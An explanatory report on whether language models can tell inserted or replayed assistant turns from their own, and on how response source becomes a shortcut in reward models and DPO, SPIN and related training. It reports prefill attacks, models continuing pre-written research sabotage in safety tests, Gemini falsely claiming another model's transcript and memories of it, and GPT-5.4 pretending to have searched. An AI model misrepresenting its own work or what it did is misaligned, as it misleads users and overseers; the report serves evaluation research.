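The standard question in the preference experiment mentioned a possible "prefill attack" and required an immediate answer. Opus 4.5 had lower balanced accuracy in every condition when it was asked only whether it had written every word of its earlier turns. Letting the model reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy on opposing reasoning from 72% to 96%.

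The wording of the question affected results most when a complete turn was inserted, which is the condition closest to a handoff in a chat. Opus 4.5 was near chance with the standard question, but reached 69% to 72% on opposing turns when it could reason first or had a list of signs to look for. G. and Lindsey asked Llama the more helpful kind of question, which listed signs such as an abrupt change of style and gave the 50% chance of a prefill.

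A warning at the start of the conversation also raised Opus 4.5's detection of opposing insertions by 24 to 28 percentage points, but in the condition with a complete inserted turn, it raised false positives for resistance from 1% to 12%.

Wording mattered at least as much when models judged complete transcripts. Six models fixed bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, and took part in everyday chats with a model in the user's role. Each then read transcripts by itself and by the others and answered whether the assistant's side was its own. (For Claude models, the researchers left out transcripts by other Claude models.) In each transcript, one model wrote all the assistant turns, so there was no handoff between them to find. Balanced accuracy, in per cent, was:

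| Model and material | Basic question | No mention of insertion | Reasoning first | List of signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench | 80 | 54 | 52 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench | 54 | 53 | 78 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench | 71 | 77 | 81 | 67 |
| GPT-5.2, SWE-bench | 41 | 42 | 55 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, everyday chat | 52 | 55 | 51 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2, everyday chat | 74 | 54 | 66 | 73 |

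When asked the basic question, Opus 4.5 looks far better than Opus 4.6 at recognising its own programming work, but Opus 4.6 does better when both models reason first. GPT-5.2 does better on chats, and Opus 4.5 on code. Four of the same researchers contributed to *Prefill awareness*, a March 2026 post by Africa, Souly and colleagues that had already described the ability as shallow and inconsistent across models and datasets.

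### When nobody asks

In the continuation task, the user's last message is just a request to keep helping. Wang and colleagues collected 38,808 continuations of the 198 conversations and had three language models classify them. Fewer than 1% of each tested model's continuations mentioned tampering.

A model may not comment on a replaced turn even when the replacement is absurd. In a conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced one turn with a passage about LangChain, a programming tool. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 answered with 100% confidence that the turn was foreign. When it only had to continue the conversation, it ignored the passage and went on with the original subject.

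Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever raised the possibility of replaced turns unprompted. In one case, the assistant's earlier turns cheerfully admitted to fraud, and Opus 4.5 replied that these were "not things I would actually say". Opus 4.5 was objecting to the content, and might have objected in the same way to a bad turn that nobody had replaced.

If anything, models were slightly less hesitant after a replaced turn. They simply continued about 3 percentage points more often than after an original turn. For Opus 4.6 the difference was 13 points, because it asked for clarification more often after original turns. The original turns may have been harder to follow.

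A replaced turn can affect the turns after it. Sonnet 4 had rated the formal list in the Richmond conversation as probably foreign, but its continuation copied the list's formal, structured style rather than the casual style of the other turns. If this happens often, the switch from a foreign turn back to the model's writing will be harder to find than the switch into the foreign turn.

### Claiming the successes

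Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a SWE-bench transcript as their own if the bug fix had worked, a bias that can look like self-recognition. In one case, Gemini claimed a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug and successfully run a test, and added that it remembered the whole thinking process.

Suppose a model solves 70% of the problems and the other models solve 30%. If it labels every successful transcript as its own and every failed one as another model's, it will correctly label 70% of its own transcripts and 70% of the others. Its balanced accuracy will be 70%, even though it used no information about who wrote them. If the solve rates are reversed, the same rule gives 30%. This could partly explain GPT-5.2's score of 41%, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

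Opus 4.6, by contrast, denied writing nearly all the SWE-bench transcripts, including most of its own successful ones, so its detection rate would look excellent in a test that contained only other models' transcripts.

A test would have to compare transcripts with the same outcome to separate authorship from success. It would also have to match them on any other quality that varies with the source, such as length or correctness.

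### Hidden tags

A more mundane clue came from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, which the researchers used to run their tests. When GPT-5.2 wrote a message through one of OpenAI's interfaces, Inspect stored the message's ID with the text. If someone later reloaded the transcript and sent it to another model through a connection that accepts only plain text, Inspect added the ID to the end of the assistant's turn, as a tag full of encoded characters. The tag appeared only in the raw request to the model, not in the viewer people use to read transcripts.

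Claude Opus 4.5 identified the replacement. In one explanation, it correctly said that a transcript was not its own, reasoning that it would not put hidden tracking data into its replies.

The researchers then compared Opus 4.5's answers with and without the tags. On chat logs, its attribution rate, presumably the share of transcripts it disowned, was 0.10 without the tags and 0.34 with them. With about 100 transcripts in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On SWE-bench, the rate fell from 0.51 without the tags to 0.43 with them, a difference of only four transcripts out of 47. The published figures for a third dataset are inconsistent, though the caption describes the change as very small.

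Like the stray quotation marks in the SemEval texts, these tags can identify a source without showing how it writes. They are worse in one way, because even a researcher who reads the transcripts carefully won't see them.

A visible tag may have affected the preference experiment too. Some models do not accept inserted reasoning directly, so the researchers put it in the visible answer, behind a tag that marks it as thinking. When Opus 4.5 detected inserted reasoning, 97% of its explanations, as classified by another model, mentioned an unusual format, mostly this tag. But the tag can't fully explain the detections, because the published examples of untouched answers also contain it, and Opus 4.5 almost never disowned untouched answers. The reasons a model gives for its verdict may not reflect what produced it.

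### Replayed transcripts in safety tests

Safety researchers often put a model into a conversation that it did not begin. One kind of test measures whether the model continues serious misconduct that the assistant has already started, such as sabotaging research. Wang and colleagues built 500 such transcripts with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.2 declined to continue the misconduct in about 94% of cases, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58%.

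When the researchers asked Opus 4.5 about the earlier turns, it denied writing them in 88% of these transcripts. If a model stops because it recognises the misconduct as someone else's, the test will overestimate how well it behaves after its own misconduct. There were no transcripts of the tested models' own misconduct for comparison, so the false-positive rate is unknown. Opus 4.6's answers on SWE-bench show that such a rate can be high. It is also unclear whether disowning the turns caused the better behaviour, since the preference experiment suggests that a model often changes course without noticing that the earlier turns came from another source.

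Ordinary conversations are a less extreme case. Wang and colleagues cite a December 2025 post by Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI on "production evaluations" as an example of tests that replay another model's transcripts. OpenAI says that in the current version of the method, developers take recent conversations with an older model, remove its reply, and have an unreleased model write a new one. Each conversation of several turns is therefore a handoff, in which the new model continues from the old model's earlier turns.

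Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, such as inventing facts, by having it continue conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2. To check how much the borrowed conversations distorted the forecasts, they later had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.4 itself. Apart from sampling noise, any difference between the two sets of misbehaviour rates must come from the earlier part of the conversation. Any difference between the second set and the rates in real use must come from the test environment, for example from tools that work differently.

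The environment caused the largest errors. The worst forecast underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is reassuring, but the two sets of conversations also differ in what users were asking for, so the comparison doesn't isolate the source of the assistant's turns. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are also closely related, so the handoff between them may be unusually smooth.

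GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assistant turns in WildChat, so the switch to a newer model is more abrupt. When Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write the final replies in 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. Here too, the users' requests had changed along with the model.

In the paper, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations. These results don't show whether a model can recognize foreign turns, because GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier assistant turns in the simulated conversations, and its task was to classify whether each conversation was a test, not to identify who wrote the assistant's side. A model could classify a conversation as real and still detect that some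 of the assistant turns don't sound like its own.

In a closer test from the same paper, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the start of a coding session and two continuations, the real one and one produced with a newer model, GPT-5.5, and simulated tools. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code and past tool results, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. So this judge could not use whatever traces the change of model left, though, as with TRACER's human judges, a trained classifier might do better.

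Foreign turns can also change a result even when the model doesn't recognize them. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports that editing a model's earlier turns changed its performance later in the conversation, and that a single turn could help, hurt or have a negligible effect. The comparison includes replays of the unedited history, which show how much the outcome varies without edits. On selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, the edits improved results more than ordinary regeneration did.

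Wang and colleagues recommend that developers track how well their models recognise inserted text. Their results and the unedited replays both suggest that a test using a replayed transcript should, at a minimum, also have the model continue a history of its own, through the same software, and answer the same question about it. Without that comparison, the model's "not me" could be due to the text's source, the outcome of the task, a hidden tag, or a tendency to disown almost everything.

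## How the source of a response can become part of its reward

A model can learn to favour one source's writing without being able to identify the source. Preference training teaches the model to predict which of two responses was labelled "chosen", and it can use any feature that helps. If one source wrote most of the chosen responses, that source's writing habits predict the label well.

Preference-training loss functions treat a change of source within the shared conversation very differently from a difference in source between the two responses.

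### The two losses

Write h for the conversation so far and y for a response. A reward model gives each response a score r(h, y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(h, y₁) − r(h, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, training minimises

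L = −log σ(r(h, y_c) − r(h, y_r))

The loss is log 2, about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and it approaches zero as the chosen response pulls ahead.

DPO reaches a similar loss without a separate reward model. As Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the derivation starts from ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a model π that earns a high reward without moving too far from a reference model π_ref, usually the chatbot before preference training. A constant β sets the price of moving away. The best such model is

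π(y|h) = π_ref(y|h) × exp(r(h, y)/β) / Z(h)

where Z(h) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(h, y) = β log(π(y|h)/π_ref(y|h)) + β log Z(h)

Nobody can calculate Z(h), because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

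L_DPO = −log σ(β log(π(y_c|h)/π_ref(y_c|h)) − β log(π(y_r|h)/π_ref(y_r|h)))

A response's score now measures how much more likely training has made it. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, their scores differ by log 4 and the predicted probability of preferring the chosen response is 0.8.

At the start of DPO training, π and π_ref are the same model, so both responses in every pair have the same implicit reward, however predictable their tokens are. The lower surprise of a model's own text matters only if it helps predict the preference label.

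### What cancels in a shared history

Any reward can be split into three parts:

r(h, y) = a(h) + b(y) + m(h, y)

Here a(h) depends only on the conversation so far, b(y) only on the response, and m(h, y) on how the two fit together. For two responses to the same history, the difference in reward is

b(y₁) − b(y₂) + m(h, y₁) − m(h, y₂)

The term a(h) cancels for the same reason that Z(h) cancels in DPO. Zhao proves that, in general, adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged.

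So a handoff in the shared history can affect the comparison only through m. Suppose judges give a bonus of 0.6 to a reply that matches the style of the assistant's earlier turns. A casual reply is worth 0.2 by itself and a tidy one 0.5. The basil chat could then come out in two ways:

| Assistant's earlier turns | Reward of the casual reply | Reward of the tidy reply | Chance that the casual reply wins |
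|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, by a person | a(h₁) + 0.2 + 0.6 | a(h₁) + 0.5 | 57% |
| Tidy, by a model | a(h₂) + 0.2 | a(h₂) + 0.5 + 0.6 | 29% |

Without the bonus, the casual reply would win 43% of the time after either history, however different a(h₁) and a(h₂) were.

OASST1, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback all compare responses to the same history or prompt, so this applies to each of them. A reward model trained on such data could still give lower raw scores after a handoff, because the training does not fix a(h). That drop would not show that the model had learned a preference against handoffs. But it would matter if a developer used raw scores to pick the best conversations from a large collection, because that means comparing scores across different histories.

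The term a(h) also remains if the training data consist of comparisons between whole conversations. If judges mostly prefer conversations that a person wrote throughout to ones that a model took over, the source of the earlier turns predicts the label directly. The same can happen when people rate single responses, because there is no comparison with a second response to the same history that would cancel a(h).

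### When the responses have different sources

If the two responses come from different sources, the difference goes straight into b(y), and nothing cancels it.

Suppose judges compare 1,000 pairs of responses, each with one from source A and one from source B, and choose A's response in 90% of them. A cue to quality, such as only one response getting the facts right, points to the chosen response in 70% of pairs. Suppose also that source and the quality cue are independent once we know which response the judges chose.

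| Cues that point to the chosen response | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Source and quality | 630 |
| Source only | 270 |
| Quality only | 70 |
| Neither | 30 |

A reward model with access to both cues does best by weighting each by its log-odds. The weights are log(0.9/0.1) = log 9 = 2.20 for source and log(0.7/0.3) = log(7/3) = 0.85 for quality. When the cues conflict, A's response scores 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35 higher, and the model gives it a 0.79 probability of being preferred. This matches the table, where source predicts the preferred response in 270 of the 340 conflicts.

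These weights are correct for this data, but the quality cue never changes which response scores higher. It only moves the model's confidence between 0.79 and 0.95. The model is right 90% of the time, the same accuracy it would have using the source alone.

On new data where source A's response is better in only half of the pairs, the model still relies on the source and is right 50% of the time, whereas the quality cue alone would have given 70%. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, define a shortcut in much this way. They divide the features of a response into those that reflect what people want and those that merely correlate with it in the training data. A reward model has learned a shortcut if its accuracy falls sharply once the second kind no longer correlates with the label. Their examples are length, tone and flattery,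 and a change of source can change all three at once.

Reinforcement learning can then magnify the weights, since a chatbot can learn to imitate source A's style. In the formula for the best model, a reward of r multiplies the odds of a response by exp(r/β). With β at 1, sounding like source A multiplies the odds by 9, and getting the facts right multiplies them by 2.3. With β at 0.5, the factors are 81 and 5.4.

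Treating the two cues as independent is a convenient assumption. If A's responses also tend to be more accurate, for reasons the label doesn't capture, the cues are correlated and the weights change. A real reward model also has to infer the source from the text.

### Perfect separation

When GPT-4o writes all of the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones, as in one *More is Less* recipe, source matches the label in every pair, so the log-odds that the GPT-4o response is the chosen one are infinite. No finite weight on source is large enough to match them, so training keeps increasing that weight.

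Suppose the quality cue is still right in 70% of pairs but has no weight yet. Training pushes the quality weight up with strength 0.4 × (1 − σ(w)), where w is the source weight and 0.4 is 70% minus 30%. The term 1 − σ(w) is the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong response.

| Source weight | Loss | Push on the quality weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.040 |
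| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0027 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000018 |

By the time the source weight reaches 5, the loss is nearly zero and the push towards quality has shrunk 75-fold.

In a model this simple, both cues are available from the first step, so quality gets some weight. With small training steps, its weight levels off near 0.42, half of what it should be, while the source weight keeps growing. A real network probably does worse, because it may need only a few examples to pick up a writer's tone but a great many to learn what a correct answer looks like, and by then there is almost no loss left to learn from.

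This doesn't happen at 90% agreement, because the source predicts the wrong response in 100 of the 1,000 pairs, and those pairs keep the loss high. Much of the training signal comes from the 70 pairs in which quality predicts the preferred response but the source doesn't.

Source can still become part of the reward when the reward is capped. Zhao describes IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed lead of the preferred response over the rejected one, instead of an ever larger lead. In the simplified squared-error version, if source alone produces that lead, the loss is zero and so is the best weight for quality.

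The quality of the rejected responses also matters. Zhao points out that if they are all obviously bad, the data may teach a preference for certain formats or refusals, but little about subtle truthfulness.

### Datasets that half the question could solve

Researchers met a similar problem years earlier in *natural language inference*. The task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowdworkers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption.

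Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It was right on 67% of SNLI, compared with 34% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%. Poliak and colleagues found similar biases in several inference datasets the same year.

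The clues came from shortcuts workers took. To write a contradiction, they often added "not" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping instead of doing what the caption described. To write something that might be true, they added a purpose or a detail, which made those sentences longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became signs that the caption implied the hypothesis.

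Models that read both sentences seem to have relied on the same clues. The best of three scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and 72.7% on the rest. Some of the examples the classifier got wrong may just be harder, but the gap suggests that the overall score overstated how well the models had learned the task.

The premise corresponds to the shared history in a preference pair, and the hypothesis-only classifier corresponds to a reward that consists entirely of b(y). High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a reward model uses the conversation. In SNLI, the same worker wrote all three hypotheses for a caption, so the clues came from how workers wrote each type of hypothesis rather than from a change of writer. But when two sources write the two responses, their ordinary writing habits are enough to provide a clue.

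*HypoNLI* (2020) traced the bias to human annotation, but Proebsting and Poliak (2024) found more of it in model-generated data. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, they gave three language models the crowdworkers' instructions. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 72% on the human-written sentences, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama 2's and 96% on GPT-4's. More than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions described someone "swimming in a pool".

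Some of the clues carried over between sources. A classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on the human ones, but one trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scored only 65% on the human ones. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain many of the same clues as the workers', but more consistently.

These datasets are past their peak use, but the problem persists. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that single words and negation alone predicted, with over 78% accuracy, which hypotheses a hypothesis-only model would be confident about.

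### Training a model to tell the sources apart

Some methods make the source of a response the training target, though this report has so far treated it as an unwanted clue. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which needs example answers but no preference labels.

SPIN is a game between two versions of one model. The current version, the opponent, answers every prompt in the dataset. The next version, the main player, learns to tell the dataset's answers from the opponent's, then becomes the opponent for the next round.

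If y is the dataset's answer, y′ the opponent's and π_t the opponent itself, the usual form of the loss is

L_SPIN = −log σ(β log(π(y|h)/π_t(y|h)) − β log(π(y′|h)/π_t(y′|h)))

This is the DPO loss with the dataset's answer as the chosen response, the model's own answer as the rejected one, and the previous version of the model as the reference. By design, the source of a response determines its label in every pair.

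The main player uses its own probabilities to classify answers, so it needs no separate classifier. It rates an answer as more likely to come from the dataset if it has raised that answer's probability since the last round. It therefore learns to detect and produce the dataset's answers in the same step.

With ideal training, one round changes the model to

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t × (p_data/π_t)^(1/β)

where p_data is the probability of an answer in the dataset. Suppose there are only two possible answers. The dataset gives the first 80% of the time, and the model gives it 20% of the time. With β at 2, one round takes the model to 50%. With β at 1, it goes straight to 80%. Training can settle only when the model's distribution matches the dataset's, which Chen and colleagues prove under the assumption that the model is able to match it.

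This differs from an ordinary dataset with perfect separation because the model writes new answers in each round. If invented statistics distinguish the model's answers from the dataset's, training makes them less common in the next round. In one published example, the model first claimed that 55% of commuters in Southampton travel by car, while the dataset's answer said that it had no current data. After one round, the model no longer gave percentages.

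In the main experiment, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter chatbot's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. After two rounds of SPIN, the chatbot scored higher than a version of the same chatbot trained with DPO on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

Chen and colleagues usually call the dataset's answers human, but when describing the experiment they say the answers come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. The experiment shows a small model improving as it learns to tell its own text from a stronger model's, so it is not evidence about human writing.

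#### The ideal reward

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, treat the game openly as a detection problem. Given a mixture of real and generated answers, the main player estimates the probability that each one is real. The ideal reward for this is

r*(h, y) = log p_data(y|h) − log p_model(y|h)

If people give a certain reply 3% of the time and the model gives it 1% of the time, its reward is log 3, about 1.10. In a mixture with equal numbers of human-written and generated replies, the probability that a person wrote that reply is 0.75.

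The formula also equals the reply's surprisal (its negative log probability) under the model minus its surprisal under the true distribution of human replies. It doesn't measure quality, so any reply that people and the model are equally likely to give gets a reward of zero, whether it is brilliant or useless. If people answer "no idea, sorry" 2% of the time and the model only 0.01% of the time, that reply gets a reward of 5.3.

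SPIN's loss determines the ideal reward only up to a constant for each prompt, because that constant cancels. SPACE determines the constant by scoring each answer separately as real or generated. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes training more stable. When the opponent's answer is identical to the dataset's, the two terms in SPIN's loss cancel, so every model has the same loss. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) makes the same criticism.

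That is an extreme case, since two long answers are rarely identical. The experiments are more persuasive. Over five rounds with Mistral-7B, SPACE's average on ten benchmarks rose steadily from 48.42 to 52.43, while SPIN's peaked at 49.33 in the third round and ended at 48.57. SPIN also lowered the rewards of *both* kinds of answer in the first round, so the model was becoming less likely to produce the answers it was supposed to imitate. The gap between the two rewards widened only because the reward for generated answers fell faster.

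### When the reference answer is worse

Rewarding a model for resembling the dataset is useful only while the dataset's responses are better than the model's own. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, point out that for many prompts the reference answer is no better than the model's, and sometimes partly worse. The loss still counts the reference answer as the preferred one.

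In a spreadsheet task, for example, the reference formula might be SUM(A1:A5) while the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5. Both give the same result, but SPIN penalises the model's version. According to *FormulaSPIN* (2026), such pairs produce contradictory training signals. Its method runs the formulas to separate real errors from differences in style.

Training on the ideal reward can make a model less accurate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, but the dataset's answers are correct only 70% of the time. If we treat all correct answers as one response and all wrong answers as another, the reward is log(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 for a correct answer and log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 for a wrong one. Perfect training with β at 1 would lower the model's accuracy to 70%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the milder part of this problem, which is that a fixed dataset limits how well the model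 can perform.

Li and colleagues begin their reply by classifying SPIN as *adversarial imitation learning*, which researchers developed largely for control problems such as robotics. In this kind of learning, one player learns a reward that separates an expert's behaviour from a learner's, and the learner then tries to earn that reward. In SPIN, one language model plays both parts. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, also group SPIN with adversarial imitation, and note that the "expert" is sometimes a large model such as GPT-4.

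Seen this way, the label in a SPIN pair is never wrong, because it records who wrote the answer. The mistake is to read it as a judgement of quality. The imitation view also suggests a practical repair. SPIN's reward has no upper limit, so one odd comparison can have a very large effect. Li and colleagues add a penalty on large rewards, under which the best reward becomes

r = (1/c) × (p_data − p_model)/(p_data + p_model)

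and always lies between −1/c and 1/c, where c sets the strength of the penalty.

Bounding the reward limits the harm but doesn't reverse it. With c at 1, the rewards in the example are smaller but have the same signs, at −0.13 for a correct answer and 0.50 for a wrong one. The bound makes imitation steadier but gives the model no signal for when to stop imitating.

The benchmark results fit that reading. After three rounds, the bounded method averaged 1.9 points higher than SPIN across four benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and 0.7 points higher with the 14-billion-parameter version. Its training was also much more stable. But the reference answers again came from UltraChat, and nobody separately checked what happened on prompts where those answers were worse than the model's.

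### When source is a fair clue

Rewarding a response for its source is right when the aim is to imitate that source. For example, a simulated user should write what a real user would have written, including typos and bad arguments, so its developer wants a high p_data.

Even then, the reward has to depend on the conversation. b(y) mostly covers traits such as short messages and missing punctuation, which a simulator could reproduce without using the history. m(h, y) covers whether a user pushes back after the assistant challenges them. Training that rewards only b(y) could produce a simulator with more realistic typos than GPT-6 Luna, but whose pushback, like Luna's, still doesn't depend on whether the assistant agreed.

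When the aim is to reward quality, a response's source can still be a reasonable guide to it. If a large model beats a tiny one in 95% of comparisons, a developer who labels all the large model's responses as chosen will usually be right and will save a lot of money. OLMo 3's pairs of responses from a large and a small Qwen3 model rely on this reasoning. It becomes less reliable as the gap in quality between the two sources narrows, and it applies only to comparisons between them.

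The source also stops being useful once there is better evidence. If a reader can see that one proof is valid and the other isn't, knowing who wrote them adds nothing. In the worked example, the quality cue was too noisy to outweigh the source. If the quality cue had been right in 95% of pairs, its weight would have been log 19 = 2.94, more than the source's 2.20. Reward models are likely to rely on source most where quality is hardest to judge, which is also where people are least likely to notice that reliance.

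One way to test whether the source of a response affects its reward is to have another model reword the response without changing its content, then compare the scores. If they differ, the reward model is responding to something other than content. That could be clearer wording, which is a real improvement, so the test works best on pairs that readers rate as equally clear.

During reinforcement learning, the reward model usually compares several answers from the same chatbot. Because these answers share a source, a preference for source A can only favour whichever one sounds most like A, and can no longer help to pick the better writer.

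## What experiments show about source in reward models and preference training

If the preferred response always comes from one source and the rejected response from another, preference training should fit the labels quickly and learn little about quality. In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues trained chatbots on such pairs and on pairs whose responses both came from the same model, then measured how often each chatbot complied with harmful requests.

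### Seven ways to fill the same pairs

The team used six base models with seven or eight billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each model to imitate 100,000 example responses, half from UltraFeedback and half from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and then applied DPO on 10,000 pairs. The prompts always came from the same SafeRLHF set, and only the responses and the labelling method changed.

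Each finished chatbot answered 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and answers that scored 5 counted as unsafe. The last column is a simple average of the six published rates.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | What decides the label | Unsafe answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe answers, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
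| GPT-4o's | The trained model's own | Source | 56% | 54% |
| A larger model's | The trained model's own | Source | 50% | 55% |
| The dataset's chosen response | The trained model's own | Source | 64% | 57% |
| Best from six similar models | Worst from the same six | A reward model | 26% | 28% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | A reward model | 30% | 22% |
| The dataset's chosen response | The dataset's rejected response | People | 27% | 26% |
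| The trained model's own best | The trained model's own worst | A reward model | 16% | 14% |

The dataset's responses, including the "human-chosen" ones, are by Alpaca models, so no row contains human writing.

Chatbots trained only on their own responses gave the fewest unsafe answers in all six cases. The researchers found the same pattern with 10,000 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF and concluded that models learn safety best from their own outputs.

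But the rows with 56% and 16% differ in how the pairs were labelled as well as in which model wrote the responses. The pairs with GPT-4o's responses were labelled by source alone, without a check of which response was safer, while a reward model made that choice for the self-generated responses. For all six models, the three recipes that labelled by source did worse than the four in which a person or a reward model judged the responses. How the pairs were labelled therefore seems to matter more than how many models wrote them.

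The recipe with eleven models better isolates the effect of mixing sources, because a reward model picked the best and worst responses there too. Models trained with it gave unsafe answers 22% of the time on average, compared with 14% for self-generated pairs. The rate was higher in all six trained models, but in three of them by only two or three requests out of 100. An even closer comparison would use a reward model to choose between GPT-4o's response and the trained model's own. The paper describes this recipe but doesn't include it in the table of safety results.

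Labelling responses by source can also do harm without any shortcut, as it can in SPIN. If the model in training already refuses a request properly, its refusal is still labelled as the rejected response, so DPO makes that refusal less likely. The safety table has no row for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4o recipe made them less safe or just failed to make them safer.

A second safety measure, which counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase as unsafe, ranks the recipes differently. By this measure, the recipe with eleven sources had the lowest rate of unsafe answers for five models and tied for the lowest on the sixth. For Llama-2-7B, the GPT-4o recipe and the self-generated one had similar rates, 64% and 66%, compared with 53% and 10% when GPT-4o rated the answers.

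The published examples suggest a reason. When asked for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, the version of Llama-2-7B trained on eleven sources began with "Sorry, but I can't", while the version trained on its own responses called the instruction "not appropriate for this platform". A list of stock phrases may miss the second refusal, so GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better measure. Still, the sources in the training data seem to have changed how the chatbots phrase a refusal, which can distort an automatic test of whether they refuse.

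### Fast training and easy labels

The training records fit the shortcut explanation. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there, as in the earlier example of perfect separation, whereas with self-generated pairs it remained fairly high and declined slowly.

Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses. For the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly all chosen responses close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0. For self-generated pairs, the two groups of scores overlapped much more.

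The team then compared the classifier's loss with the rate of unsafe answers across models and recipes. Chatbots were least safe when the labels were very easy for the classifier and safest when they were moderately difficult. Unsafe answers became more common again with the most difficult labels, perhaps because those pairs contained too little information about safety or contradicted one another.

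The classifier shows that the pairs contain an easy cue, but not that DPO relied on it or that it is unrelated to safety. If every chosen response were a refusal and every rejected one a set of dangerous instructions, a classifier could separate them just as easily and the loss might fall just as fast, yet the pairs would be good training data. The shortcut explanation is plausible because such a low loss came with such poor safety. But recipes that label by source also tend to produce easily separable pairs, so this comparison can't show whether the source labels or the easy separability made safety worse.

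To find the cue, the researchers started with the recipe that uses the dataset's chosen responses and removed three candidate cues one at a time. Before any removal, the unsafe-answer rate was 51%, matching the figure for Llama-2-7B.

| Change to the pairs | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Similar average length for chosen and rejected responses | 49% |
| Stray role labels, list symbols and similar marks removed | 60% |
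| Only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt, as scored by GPT-4 | 53% |

None of the changes helped. With 100 test requests, even the rise to 60% could easily be chance. So length, format or relevance alone is unlikely to explain most of the problem. They could still matter together, because removing one cue leaves the others in place. Matching average lengths also doesn't match the lengths within each pair. We would also expect these changes to fail if the labels were the problem, because cleaning up a good refusal doesn't help if it is still labeled as the rejected response.

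Wang and colleagues describe the damage as specific to safety. When they repeated the comparison with general prompts from UltraFeedback, each model's average over five benchmarks differed by at most two percentage points between recipes. But the choice of source did affect general abilities in at least one model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, where changes in opposite directions offset each other in the average. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 37% with the GPT-4o recipe and 47% with the original UltraFeedback pairs. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, it scored 50% with the GPT-4o recipe and 39% with the original pairs.

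### What reward models learn about 21 sources

In most preference data, source and label agree only some of the time. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied reward models trained on data of this kind. For each pair, they compared how well a reward model predicts the user's choice when the pair is in its training data and when it is not. The difference is the pair's *counterfactual memorization*:

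M = (average p when the pair is in the training data) − (average p when it is not)

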